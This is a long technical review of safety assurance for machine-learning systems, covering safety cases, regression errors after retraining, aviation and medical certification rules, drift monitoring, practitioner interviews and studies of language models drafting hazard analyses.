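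*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a system from the British company Wayve, where one co-author works. A single neural network performs the whole driving task, so engineers cannot make separate safety arguments for a detector and a planner. The paper instead divides the case by activity. It splits development into requirements, testing and the period after release, and divides these into 15 stages in total. Each stage is examined for its people, machines, methods, materials and organisational environment, and for how the quality of each was measured, which gives at least 150 subcases.

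The published extracts cover requirements documents, the qualifications of testers and the methods for monitoring vehicles after release. For example, the evidence that a test manager is suitable is a CV and a report that checks it. The extracts include no results on how the vehicle drives, and their worksheets have no column for defeaters. They show how to organise a large case, but not whether the vehicle is safe. Chen and colleagues concede that their qualitative criteria are not enough to judge complex evidence.

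### Complete arguments with weak evidence

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, has criticised GSN for showing how an argument is structured but not how anyone validated its content. Chen and colleagues, who report her criticism, think it applies to other notations too. SMIRK supports her criticism because its argument tree is complete, yet the verification report behind the claim that the model meets its requirements uses a looser limit than the requirement does.

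Mathematical evidence needs the same scrutiny. Imrie and colleagues also checked their vehicle with model-checking software, which calculates probabilities from a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour. As printed, their formulas require a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions, because the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal" are swapped. The results suggest that only the printed text is wrong, but a reviewer who merely confirmed that the case contained a formal proof would have missed the error.

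Small doubts also accumulate. If the top claim needed all of 150 independent subclaims to be true and engineers were 99 per cent sure of each, their confidence in the top claim would be 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. That figure is too low, since a vehicle can be safe even if a tester's CV is out of date. But the diagram does not show which subclaims matter most, so someone has to decide where weak evidence would be dangerous.

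An explicit safety case lets other people find its weak points. Anyone can trace SMIRK's requirement on sequences to its test result and see that the limits differ, which would be impossible if the team had published only a certificate. This scrutiny depends on openness, which companies resist. Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, and the researchers largely removed the record of which partner had done what. They accept that this weakens the study.

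### Looking for support instead of failure

Someone asked to show that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is. Engineers sometimes draw up the argument only after making the decisions, and then use it to defend them. Writers also shape the argument around what they expect readers to ask. One of SMIRK's data requirements is that the data include both positive and negative examples, and Borg and colleagues say they added this requirement mainly to match earlier work and pre-empt assessors' questions. Negative examples turned out to be the weakest part of their data.

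Defeaters address this tendency by making the search for reasons against a claim part of the job. A reviewer of SMIRK could have recorded the concern that the check for unfamiliar inputs might reject some kinds of pedestrian more than others. Resolving it would have required no new tests, because the results already included the counts for the construction worker. In AMLAS-RL, the trials that started near the obstacle served the same purpose, although they were not labelled as a defeater.

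A team can record only the doubts that occur to it, and may prefer those it can easily refute. Chen and colleagues themselves list confirmation bias and how to handle defeaters in practice among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0. Doubts from outside the team are more useful, especially from people who gain nothing from an early release.

### The size of the paperwork

The safety case for SMIRK required 34 artefacts for one function on an empty road, and Borg and colleagues call the result considerable even for such a restricted domain. A two-year project involving several organisations produced it. A safety case for city traffic would have to cover far more kinds of object, weather and behaviour.

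The number overstates the extra work, however. Six of the 34 artefacts are argument patterns that AMLAS supplies and the team adapts, and six are the completed arguments. The other 22 are requirements, descriptions, datasets, logs, test results and the model itself, most of which a careful team would keep anyway. The SMIRK team also built a prototype before starting the formal process and could still use what it learned, so a company need not write a safety case for every early experiment.

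Templates and software can reduce the remaining effort. Chen and colleagues record their subcases in spreadsheets and plan a tool that will draw the diagrams from them. The tool would save drafting time, but it would also make it easier to produce a large case that nobody has read closely. The published documents contained both limits for SMIRK's sequences, and a tool that checked only whether each requirement had a test result would have accepted them.

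## Repeated development cycles and retraining after release

A safety case applies to one version of a model. If Borg and colleagues retrained SMIRK's detector to stop mistaking cones for people, their published test results would describe a network that SMIRK no longer used. Approval also covers only one version, because an assessor spends months examining a finished design. ML teams keep changing their designs, and much of what they learn comes from the field after release. If an assessment takes six months and the team trains a better version every month, the model will be six versions old when it is approved.

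Developers of ordinary software have largely given up such long cycles. Under DevOps (development and operations), the people who write a program and the people who run it work together, release small changes often, and use reports on each change to plan the next. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, contrast this with the fixed order of tests in the V-model.

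Safety is a reason to keep changing a model. The National Academies find that many ML systems work in an open world, where they encounter things that no one could have included in the training data. When a new kind of vehicle appears on the roads, a team developing self-driving vehicles has to collect training and verification images of it, retrain the perception model, and change how its own vehicles plan a path around it. The National Academies call this process an "outer loop" and want it built into such systems.

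### A hundred new errors in a better model

Suppose a team runs an old model and a retrained model on the same 10,000 test cases. The old model gets 95 per cent right and the retrained one 96 per cent.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 9,400 | 100 |
| **Old model wrong** | 200 | 300 |

The improvement is almost certainly real. If the models were equally good and the cases independent, each of the 300 cases on which they differ would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split as uneven as 200 to 100 would occur less than once in a million comparisons. But the new model also fails on 100 cases that the old one handled correctly. The team has to compare the models case by case to find this out, because with 500 errors by the old model and 400 by the new one, the number of new failures could be anything from 0 to 400.

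The update increases total harm if the average new error does more than twice as much harm as the average error it fixed. No safety engineer has examined the new errors either. Before the old model was approved, engineers had studied its 500 failures and designed safeguards around them. For example, they set a speed limit of 10 metres per second in thick fog because the old detector found signs reliably from 23 metres away. If the new detector is better in every other condition but has to be within 18 metres of a sign in such fog, the limit should fall to about 8.5 metres per second, but nobody could tell this from the overall accuracy.

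The team should therefore sort the new failures by scenario and severity before it decides anything. Suppose 60 of the 100 are images with a low sun behind the sign. If the test data contain 300 such images and the old model failed on 10, the miss rate in low sun has risen from 3 to 23 per cent. This is a new hazard cause, and the team can reject the model or add low-sun images and retrain it. A realistic rule would forbid new errors in the most dangerous scenarios and limit them elsewhere. Forbidding all new errors would be unworkable, because even retraining on the same data from a different random starting point changes some answers.

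Developers who study the failures and adjust the model to those 100 images turn them from test data into development data. The verification team can slow this down by describing the problem ("low sun behind the sign") and leaving the developers to find their own examples. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a detector passes by luck. A detector exactly at the permitted limit has a 1 in 20 chance of passing a test at 95 per cent confidence. If a team submits 20 such detectors, each to a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

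### Which evidence survives

Retraining does not invalidate the whole safety case. An update to the stop-sign detector that changes only the training data and weights would affect the evidence as follows.

| Evidence | After retraining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis of the vehicle | Reuse after a check | A missed sign is as dangerous as before |
| Safety requirements | Reuse | They do not depend on the weights |
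| Checks on the old training images | Reuse | The images and labels are the same, but new images need the same checks |
| Verification images | Reuse with care | Developers must not have seen them, and they must still resemble the road |
| Test results | Regenerate | They describe the old weights |
| Alarm threshold and calibration | Regenerate | A score of 0.02 may now mean a different probability |
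| Reference data for the runtime monitor | Regenerate | The monitor compares inputs with training images, which have changed |
| Trials of the emergency brake | Reuse in part | The brake is the same, but the detector may now fail in different conditions |
| Tests in the complete vehicle | Regenerate | Other components may react differently to the new outputs |

The verification images and the test results are easy to confuse, but a team can reuse the images to regenerate the results. Most of the work is in finding the signs. Once a team has stored recordings of 15,000 signs, it can run the new model on them overnight, so regenerating a result may take only computing time. Recordings are not enough when the model controls the vehicle. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one, the camera would have recorded different images from that point on, so the team needs a simulator or a test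 track.

### Aviation's W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has added a second V to the V-model for learning. Before deep learning, software testers had already added a second V to form a W. Testing accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the activity in a software project, but the V-model left extensive testing until the program was complete. The testers' second V let them start work on the tests during the design.

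Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the W-shaped process and the closely related one in the draft industry standard. Engineers first use the aircraft system's requirements to derive requirements for the "ML constituent", which is the model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. They then define the data they need, collect and label it, split it into separate sets, and train the model. At the middle peak of the W, they verify the trained model on independent data. They then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, verify the converted version, integrate it, and check it against the system requirements.

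The second verification is necessary because the model installed on the aircraft differs slightly from the one that was trained. An aircraft's computer has less memory than the powerful machines used for training and may store each weight with fewer digits. If the detector raises an alarm above a probability of 0.01, a sign that scored 0.0101 in the laboratory may score 0.0098 after rounding and no longer trigger the alarm. EASA therefore requires the applicant to document every such transformation and show that it does not degrade the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to check this on the assembled system, because they cannot do so by testing each piece of software or hardware alone.

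EASA calls the whole body of evidence learning assurance. Its purpose is to justify confidence that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on unfamiliar and slightly disturbed inputs. One objective requires a numerical bound on how much worse the model may do on new data. A simple bound of this kind, Hoeffding's inequality, applies to test cases drawn at random from the conditions of use:

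gap ≤ √( ln(M/δ) / (2n) )

The gap is the amount by which the true error rate may exceed the measured one, n is the number of test cases, δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, and M is the number of candidate models tested on those cases. With 10,000 cases, a δ of 0.05 and a single model, the gap is at most 1.2 percentage points, so a team that measures an accuracy of 96 per cent can claim an accuracy of at least 94.8 per cent. With 50 candidates, the gap grows to 1.9 points. A team can therefore test many candidates if it counts them all. However, the formula assumes that the team fixed all 50 candidates before seeing any result. An iterative team designs each version in response to the last score, so it needs a wider margin or fresh data.

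Christensen and colleagues report criticism that some of EASA's objectives can be verified only by experiment and others not at all. EASA sponsored a research project, MLEAP, to find workable methods. Its researchers concluded that even deciding whether data are complete is difficult, because engineers would need to know the exact extent and distribution of what the aircraft will encounter.

Before approval, the W-shaped process lets engineers return to the data or the requirements when verification fails. It offers much less for changes after approval. A change to the computer that runs the model triggers an impact analysis to decide which objectives the applicant must meet again, and the earlier certification does not carry over automatically. The Swiss company Daedalean worked through the process with EASA for two vision systems, one that guides landings and one that detects other aircraft,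 but both reports left changes after certification for later study.

Christensen and colleagues propose adding an operations phase from DevOps, so that monitoring in service can lead engineers to reconsider the requirements and even the architecture. They would keep the top-level requirements fixed, because subsystems from different suppliers have to fit together, but allow changes to the more detailed requirements for each subsystem. They acknowledge that this flexibility has drawbacks and that aircraft hardware cannot be revised on the same schedule as software. The proposal shows where an update would enter the process but does not specify how much evidence a regulator should require for each one.

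### Certifying the process or the product

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. Its first approvals will cover only learned AI. The FAA also thinks the joint standard that European and American industry is drafting concentrates on how a team develops a model and gives too little attention to the model itself. It wants applicants to set requirements on measurable properties, such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

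This disagreement matters for updates because evidence about a process can remain valid after retraining if the team repeats the process exactly, whereas evidence about a particular model has to be produced again. EASA allows some reliance on process evidence, and an applicant who wants credit for the training process must qualify the tools that carry it out. But a sound process can still produce a model with 100 new errors, as happened in the worked example, where no one made a mistake. Process evidence can reduce how much inspection is needed, but the team must still compare the old and new outputs.

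Some models are easy to retest after retraining. The avionics company Collins Aerospace agreed with the FAA on how to show compliance for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, who decide whether to follow them. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Engineers can run that slower algorithm on the ground to generate as many correct answers as they want, then compare a retrained network's answers with them. This method isn't available for a network that recognises stop signs, because no such algorithm exists for that task.

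### The joint standard is late

The aviation standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, are writing the common standard under two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The two bodies were then still working through about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot. The standard was not ready by June, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

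The first issue of the new aviation standard will cover only models that learn offline from labelled data and do not adapt in service. Aviation grades functions by design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would not affect safety. The standard will not apply above level C, so it excludes the most critical functions. Its drafters treat a deployed model like any other software, which is qualified only if it is correct, so a retrained model must be qualified as a new item. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

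EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports plans for a second proposal in 2026 to apply them in each part of the industry. A third issue of its guidance, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) lists sensitivity to model updates among the ways AI differs from conventional software, and suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift. The suggestion is sensible, but it does not provide an accepted method for approving the retrained model.

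### Approving medical updates in advance

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs a new review before it sells a device with a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

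A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and deliver the update to users. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes could affect one another.

For example, the manufacturer of a model that marks suspected wrist fractures on X-rays might declare that it will retrain the model on images from two new types of scanner. Its protocol would specify who confirms each fracture, which parts of the model may change, how many images from each scanner the test must include, and what score the new version must reach. If a version misses its target, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version under the plan. The plan does not cover extending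 the model to hip fractures or letting it replace the doctor's reading. Changes like these need a new submission when they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and a change to the plan itself generally needs one too.

The approach allows repeated updates to an approved model by having the FDA review the rules for changing it. The manufacturer then applies those rules itself, without an FDA review of each version before release. The safety of each update therefore depends on how well the acceptance criteria cover what can go wrong. A protocol that only required overall accuracy to stay level would allow the release of the model with 100 new errors. A better protocol would also limit the number of newly missed displaced fractures, which do more harm if a doctor overlooks them.

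Criteria that compare each version with its predecessor can also let performance decline gradually. Suppose the protocol permits the detection rate for fractures in children to fall by up to one percentage point with each new version, to allow for chance variation. Ten updates could each pass and together lower the rate by ten points. Comparing every version with the one that the FDA reviewed, or with a fixed minimum, prevents this decline.

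### What ISO/TS 24971-2 adds on drift

Medical device manufacturers manage risk according to ISO 14971 outside the United States and largely within it. The standard requires them to collect and review information about a device after its release, and to act if a risk has become unacceptable. It contains nothing specific to machine learning (ML), so ISO published a companion document, ISO/TS 24971-2, in June 2026 (ISO, 2026). According to its final draft (ISO, 2026), the document explains how each existing clause of ISO 14971 applies to a device that uses ML, without creating a new process or expanding the standard's requirements.

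The draft treats retraining as a normal part of a device's life and distinguishes two ways of doing it. In planned retraining, the manufacturer collects patient data and periodically produces a new version. In continuous learning, the model adjusts its parameters with each new patient. Continuous learning is much harder to reconcile with testing, because two hospitals that start with identical devices will have different, untested ones within weeks. The draft also advises manufacturers to fix their acceptance criteria before development, because test results could otherwise influence the choice of criteria. This matters even more for the fifth version than for the first, since by then the team knows what scores its models tend to reach.

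The fullest review is NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). NSF, which certifies products and advises manufacturers, considers the post-release material the most demanding part of the ISO document. Where performance after release affects safety, ISO now expects the risk management plan to define what triggers retraining, when the manufacturer will return to an earlier version, and how often it will check for drift. The plan must also cover version control for the device, the model, the training data and the test data. Without version control, a manufacturer restoring an older model might not know which data had produced it.

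NSF mainly criticises ISO for naming the problems without helping manufacturers to quantify them. The document mentions thresholds for detecting drift, sample sizes and the reliability of annotations, but develops none of them. This leaves manufacturers to work out calculations such as the following. Suppose the wrist model should find 95 per cent of fractures, and a hospital confirms 200 fractures a month by other means. The model will miss 10 in an average month. If the manufacturer investigates whenever the count reaches 17, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every three and a half years. But if the true detection rate falls to 92 per cent, the model will miss an average of 16 a month, and the count will reach 17 in only 43 per cent of months. On average, the manufacturer will take a little over two months to start investigating, and in that time about 14 more patients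 will leave with an undetected fracture than if the rate had stayed at 95 per cent.

A lower threshold would reveal the decline sooner but cause more false alarms. A small hospital with 20 fractures a month could hardly detect the decline, since the expected number of misses would rise only from 1 to 1.6. Pooling results from several hospitals would help, but a fault limited to one hospital's scanner could then go unnoticed in the combined results. ISO leaves these decisions to the manufacturer, which NSF finds arguably appropriate for a document of its kind.

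ISO also excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF calls this boundary "conceptually leaky" because such models meet the document's definition of machine learning and some devices use them only to sort cases into categories. A manufacturer with a hybrid device has to decide for itself whether the document applies and record its reasons.

### Railways and the safety case that changes with the model

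*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance of ML-based Systems in the Railway Domain* (2023), by Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, combines MLOps with systems engineering and safety assurance in a single workflow. MLOps is the ML version of DevOps, with automated steps for preparing data, training, testing and releasing models. The workflow is intended for driverless trains on open track, which need learned perception to detect people and obstacles that a fenced metro line would keep out. Experience from operation feeds into the next development cycle, and safety work is part of each cycle instead of following at the end. The paper outlines the process and the obstacles to automating it, but does not report on trains that have run safely under it.

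The team has to update the safety case with each release. A workable method is to give every piece of evidence a version number and record which claims depend on it. When the team replaces model 12 with model 13, software can mark the claims that rest on model 12's test results as unsupported until new results arrive. If the team only adds images of snow, the claims about the hazard analysis still hold, but those about the data, the model and the monitor need review again. The National Academies mention UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as an example of safety cases that evolve in this way.

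Automation handles the bookkeeping well, but it could have accepted SMIRK's mismatched limits. It also would not detect that the 100 new errors involve low sun unless somebody had written a claim about low sun. Monthly releases make this worse, because reviewers who approve twelve nearly identical safety cases a year will tend to read them less closely. A list of changes, with the new failures at the top, would direct reviewers' attention better than a complete new document.

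### An update that made cars brake

A new software version can quickly introduce a hazard, as a Tesla update did in October 2021. Tesla sent new driver assistance software to cars in a test programme, and owners soon reported false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. According to Tesla's recall report to the US road safety regulator, two chips in the car's computer could lose communication with each other after the car woke from certain standby modes. The neural networks on one chip then ran less consistently and produced wrong velocities for other vehicles, and the braking system reacted to these errors. Tesla withdrew the update within about a day and then released a corrected version. The recall covered 11,704 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

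Tests on stored images would not have revealed the fault, because the networks malfunctioned only when the car's computer was in a particular state. This supports EASA's insistence on verifying the converted model inside the complete system. The episode also shows the value of releasing to a limited group and keeping the previous version ready, although the first warning still came from drivers on public roads.

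A team can reduce that exposure by running the new model in shadow mode, in which it receives live camera images but cannot control the vehicle. Engineers compare its outputs with the old model's and examine the differences. Shadow mode would probably have a good chance of exposing false braking commands like Tesla's if it ran on the same hardware after the same standby modes. It cannot show how other drivers would respond to the new model's behaviour.

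### Freezing or updating

A frozen model's test results still apply to it, but they reflect the conditions at the time of testing and become less relevant as signs, vehicles and weather change. An updated model may suit current conditions better, but there is less evidence for it. A simplified calculation shows how a team could balance fit to current conditions against the amount of evidence.

Suppose changes in the world increase a fleet's missed signs by d per month, every month. Each update removes the accumulated increase, but its undiscovered regressions cause r extra misses on average before engineers correct them. If the team updates every T months, the average number of extra misses per month is

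d·T/2 + r/T

which is lowest when T = √(2r/d). With d = 2 and r = 36, the best interval is six months, at a cost of 12 extra misses a month. Monthly updates would cause 37 and an update every two years about 25. If better regression tests reduced r to 9, the best interval would shorten to three months and the cost would halve to 6. Careful testing can therefore make frequent updates safer, even though it makes each one slower to prepare.

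No team knows d and r this precisely, and the world does not change at a steady rate. A government may introduce a new road sign on a single day. The misses also differ in severity, so a team should weight them as it did in training. Still, the formula shows why a team should not always freeze its model or always update it. A lift controller in a building that never changes has a d close to zero and should probably keep its model for years. A vehicle in a growing city has a larger d, and its manufacturer needs an efficient way to regenerate evidence.

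When a serious hazard appears in the field, the team can leave the model's weights unchanged and restrict where the vehicle operates, add the troublesome signs to a map, or lower the speed limit in the affected conditions. Engineers can check such changes by conventional means much sooner than they can verify a retrained network. The restriction can stay in force until the new model has passed its tests, so the team does not have to choose immediately between a model known to be faulty and an untested replacement.

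## Labour, expertise and adoption in working teams

People have to analyse, test and review a learned component, and repeat much of this work after each retraining. SMIRK's safety case required 34 artefacts for one function on an empty road. A company that releases a new model every month may not have the time or staff for this.

### What practitioners say

Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people for half an hour each about how they look for hazards in AI systems. They recruited participants through personal connections and referrals, and had to approach 37 people. They suspect the subject put people off, because admitting you know of a risk can create liability. Two of the eight participants asked to see the questions beforehand.

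All eight interviewees thought it important to consider hazards, but only one described a formal process that the company tracked. Interviewees said that teams use formal processes mainly where regulators require them, as in aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, some organisations avoid looking for hazards because they could then be blamed for knowing about them.

Time was another obstacle. One participant had tried their own hazard analysis method at a company, which liked the thinking it prompted but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Another said the work never ends, because a team that finishes reviewing one version of a system has to start on the next. Learned models make this harder, since nobody can test every input and analysts struggle to break the system into parts to find the source of a problem. The teams kept their records in spreadsheets, which they had to update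 by hand. One company knew of specialised software but would not pay for it, and the participant who worked there thought the available products "clunky".

Some of the obstacles were social. One team left its designer out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Engineers elsewhere withheld details from a safety team they considered not technical enough. One company paid a bonus to employees who had reported a possible failure that later happened. As described, the scheme would pay nothing to an employee whose report led to a repair that prevented the failure.

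Eight interviews can show that these obstacles exist but not how common they are. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), most of them for an hour, between June and August 2022. The participants assessed, managed or researched the social and ethical risks of ML systems, and only two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed each for ten minutes.

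Participants strongly agreed that both methods would give their work useful structure. They liked FMEA's ordered steps but noticed that it does not prompt analysts to consider how people will use the system. STPA does, because it starts with the people affected and what they could lose. But STPA needs a diagram of the system and its boundary, and one research scientist said it was very difficult to get ML teams to write down a model of the entire system. Another expected similar trouble with FMEA, since nobody can list a large model's functions as separate parts.

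Participants were much less optimistic about adoption. A product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and thought companies would have to hire a new type of person. Companies judge product teams by what they launch and research teams by what they publish, so few people support anything that delays a launch or a publication. Participants wanted concrete evidence that STPA works before exploring it. Their approval of the methods is weak evidence, since none of them had a background in safety engineering and they were reacting to a five-minute explanation.

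### A legal reason to do the work

If teams use formal methods mainly where regulators demand them, new regulation should change what they do. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk-management system throughout the product's life. It follows the same steps as the safety process in other industries, from identifying foreseeable risks to judging whether the remaining ones are acceptable. The Act also ranks risk-control measures in the same order as ISO and IEC standards.

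The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover. Article 9 does not apply directly to cars, trains or aircraft, which have their own approval rules, but those rules must take the Act's requirements into account.

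Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but the usual severity scales leave out fundamental rights. ISO 26262, for example, rates severity from no injuries to fatal injuries. If a hiring model wrongly rejected 300 applicants because of their age, nobody would be injured, so under this standard the error would get the lowest severity rating and require no integrity level or further analysis.

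A team could replace injury with other criteria, such as how many people the error affects and whether they can have it corrected. The Act applies similar criteria to decide which uses count as high-risk. But the team would still have to decide whether 300 lost interviews are worse than one wrongly refused benefit. Likelihood is no easier to rate. One researcher told Rismani and colleagues that with some social harms you cannot tell whether the probability is 10 or 90 per cent.

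### Documents that the other profession cannot check

Safety engineers may not know how models fail, and ML engineers may not know how those failures lead to harm, so each group can sign the other's documents without having checked them. A safety engineer who reads that a detector found 95 per cent of the road signs in held-out images may not think to ask whether the training data contained other frames of the same signs. An ML engineer who reads that drivers can easily control a missed stop cannot tell whether this is true of a driver who has stopped watching the road. Some errors are visible only when someone reads both groups' documents together. For example, the ML engineers may allow for the harm of a missed sign in the loss weights, and the safety engineers may allow for it again in the alarm threshold.

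*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) divides competence in safety engineering into knowledge of the technical domain, knowledge of standards, experience of how systems fail in operation, understanding of the context of use, and judgement. Siddique argues that almost nobody is strong in all five. His example is a care robot whose arm moves unexpectedly. The risk is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not react to a warning. Someone who knows only the robot's software could not give these ratings. The list has no separate entry for how models learn, so a team that used it to choose members could still have nobody able to question the training data.

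The gap may involve more than two professions. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), which concerns the semiconductor industry rather than safety, finds that teams there have to combine ML and software engineering with fields such as applied physics. Small companies may instead have too few specialists. One of Martelaro and colleagues' interviewees said that many employ only data scientists and expect them to do the engineering as well.

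Reviewing individual failures together would probably help teams more than exchanging finished documents. An ML engineer could bring the 20 stop signs that the detector missed by the widest margin, and a safety engineer could say what would have happened at each junction. Neither would need the other's training to follow the discussion.

### A thousand hazards for two dollars

Hong and colleagues want developers without safety training to be able to carry out a hazard analysis, and they use a language model to reduce the work. They demonstrate this with GPT-4o on an invented chatbot that extends AllTrails by recommending hiking trails.

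The developers first asked the model who could be affected, including people who never use the product. It listed 20 groups, such as local businesses and the organisations that manage trails. For each group, the model suggested what its members value and turned this into losses, for a total of 145. It then listed states of the system that could lead to each loss, producing 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars. The model merged these into 50, with a person deciding how finely to distinguish them.

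The chatbot had hardly any controls to analyse, so Hong and colleagues asked the model to propose new ones and got 10 to 15 for each hazard. They chose which to adopt, drew the resulting control structure, and had the model look for ways each control could fail. One of the new controls was a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot, but the analysis showed that nothing ensured anyone would look at it, or keep looking after too many notifications. Hong and colleagues concluded that the product also needed automatic alerts, a procedure for eliminating false ones, and someone to check on the operator every month.

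That finding is useful, and it came from the steps of STPA rather than from unusual insight by the model. The earlier choices of hazards and controls are less reassuring. One of the 50 hazards was that the chatbot might recommend trails during hazardous conditions, which Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated without the analysis. This was the hazard most likely to injure a hiker, but they designed controls for three others: poor personalisation, the lack of monitoring, and users' inability to withdraw consent. One suggestion for better personalisation was to connect users' social media accounts, which creates privacy risks of its own.

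The method shifts a team's work from writing hazards to reading them. At one minute each, reviewing 1,159 hazards would take more than 19 hours. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis quickly becomes unmanageable. They did not measure how many of the hazards were real or how many the model missed.

### How good the drafts are

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of such drafts by testing nine language models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses that certified engineers had produced for real vehicle projects. All 3,000 cases concern one malfunction, in which a vehicle produces drive force when it should not. Given a traffic scenario and three worked examples, each model had to describe the hazardous event, say who was at risk, and rate the severity, exposure and controllability that set the integrity level.

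The models scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored more than 0.20 for describing how the event would unfold. Another language model assigned these scores by comparing each answer with the engineers' version, and its scores closely matched human experts' scores on a sample. The low scores may be partly unfair. In one published example, the model's answer leaves out the downhill road that the engineers mention, but the printed scenario doesn't mention a slope either.

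The models' ratings were poor. Wu and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each integrity level and averaged them, so rare levels counted as much as common ones. The best model scored 0.261. A few fixed rules, such as giving any case with a pedestrian or cyclist the highest severity, scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. For controllability alone, the rules beat 13 of the 18. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car already slowing down. The model rated the situation hard to control and assigned ASIL D, while the engineers had assigned ASIL B.

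That error would waste effort, but the opposite error could remove protection. Of the cases that needed an integrity level, the models rated 14.9 per cent as needing none. When Wu and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0 per cent. Yet the same change raised the share of correct integrity levels for most of the models, probably because many cases in the dataset need no level, so a model that gives this answer more often is right more often. A company that chose its prompt by accuracy could therefore pick the more dangerous one.

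In the process industries, *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models, including GPT-4o, on the same diagram of pipes and instruments. All four produced worksheets that closely resembled an expert's, with F1 scores for similarity above 86 per cent. But only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios made sense. Most of the suggested safeguards were procedures for people to follow rather than changes to the plant.

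These results cast doubt on studies that only count hazards. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) reports that a model-driven analysis was up to 80 per cent faster than a manual one and identified 20 per cent more hazards. For example, if engineers found 100 real hazards and a model listed 120, of which 37 per cent were valid, the model would have found only about 44 real ones. The share of valid hazards may be much higher for vehicles, but counting hazards does not measure it.

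| Study | What the models did well | What they did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Named the people at risk (above 0.95 out of 1) | Rated 14.9% of cases that needed an integrity level as needing none |
| Lee and colleagues | Matched the expert's worksheet (F1 above 86%) | Produced 63 to 81% invalid scenarios |

Earlier tests with STPA support the same conclusion. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) found ChatGPT moderately useful on simple systems and worse on more complex ones. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested ChatGPT on an emergency brake and concluded that it may be too unreliable to use without human intervention. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in stand-alone analyses by ChatGPT and Gemini.

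Language models may be more dependable for clerical work. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) present free software that uses them to complete an analysis and track its links. They report high accuracy. This would help teams that now trace these links in spreadsheets, and an engineer can check a proposed link between a hazard and a loss in seconds.

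### Reviewing a draft

Almost everyone who proposes these tools wants a person to review the output. The reviewer can remove invalid hazards, but hazards the model missed won't be in the output.

Siddique describes four ways a model's draft can weaken an engineer's own search for hazards. The draft's categories shape what she looks for. Checking its entries takes time she could have spent looking for others. She may doubt a hazard that the model did not mention. Finally, managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort on checking, but he has not measured this.

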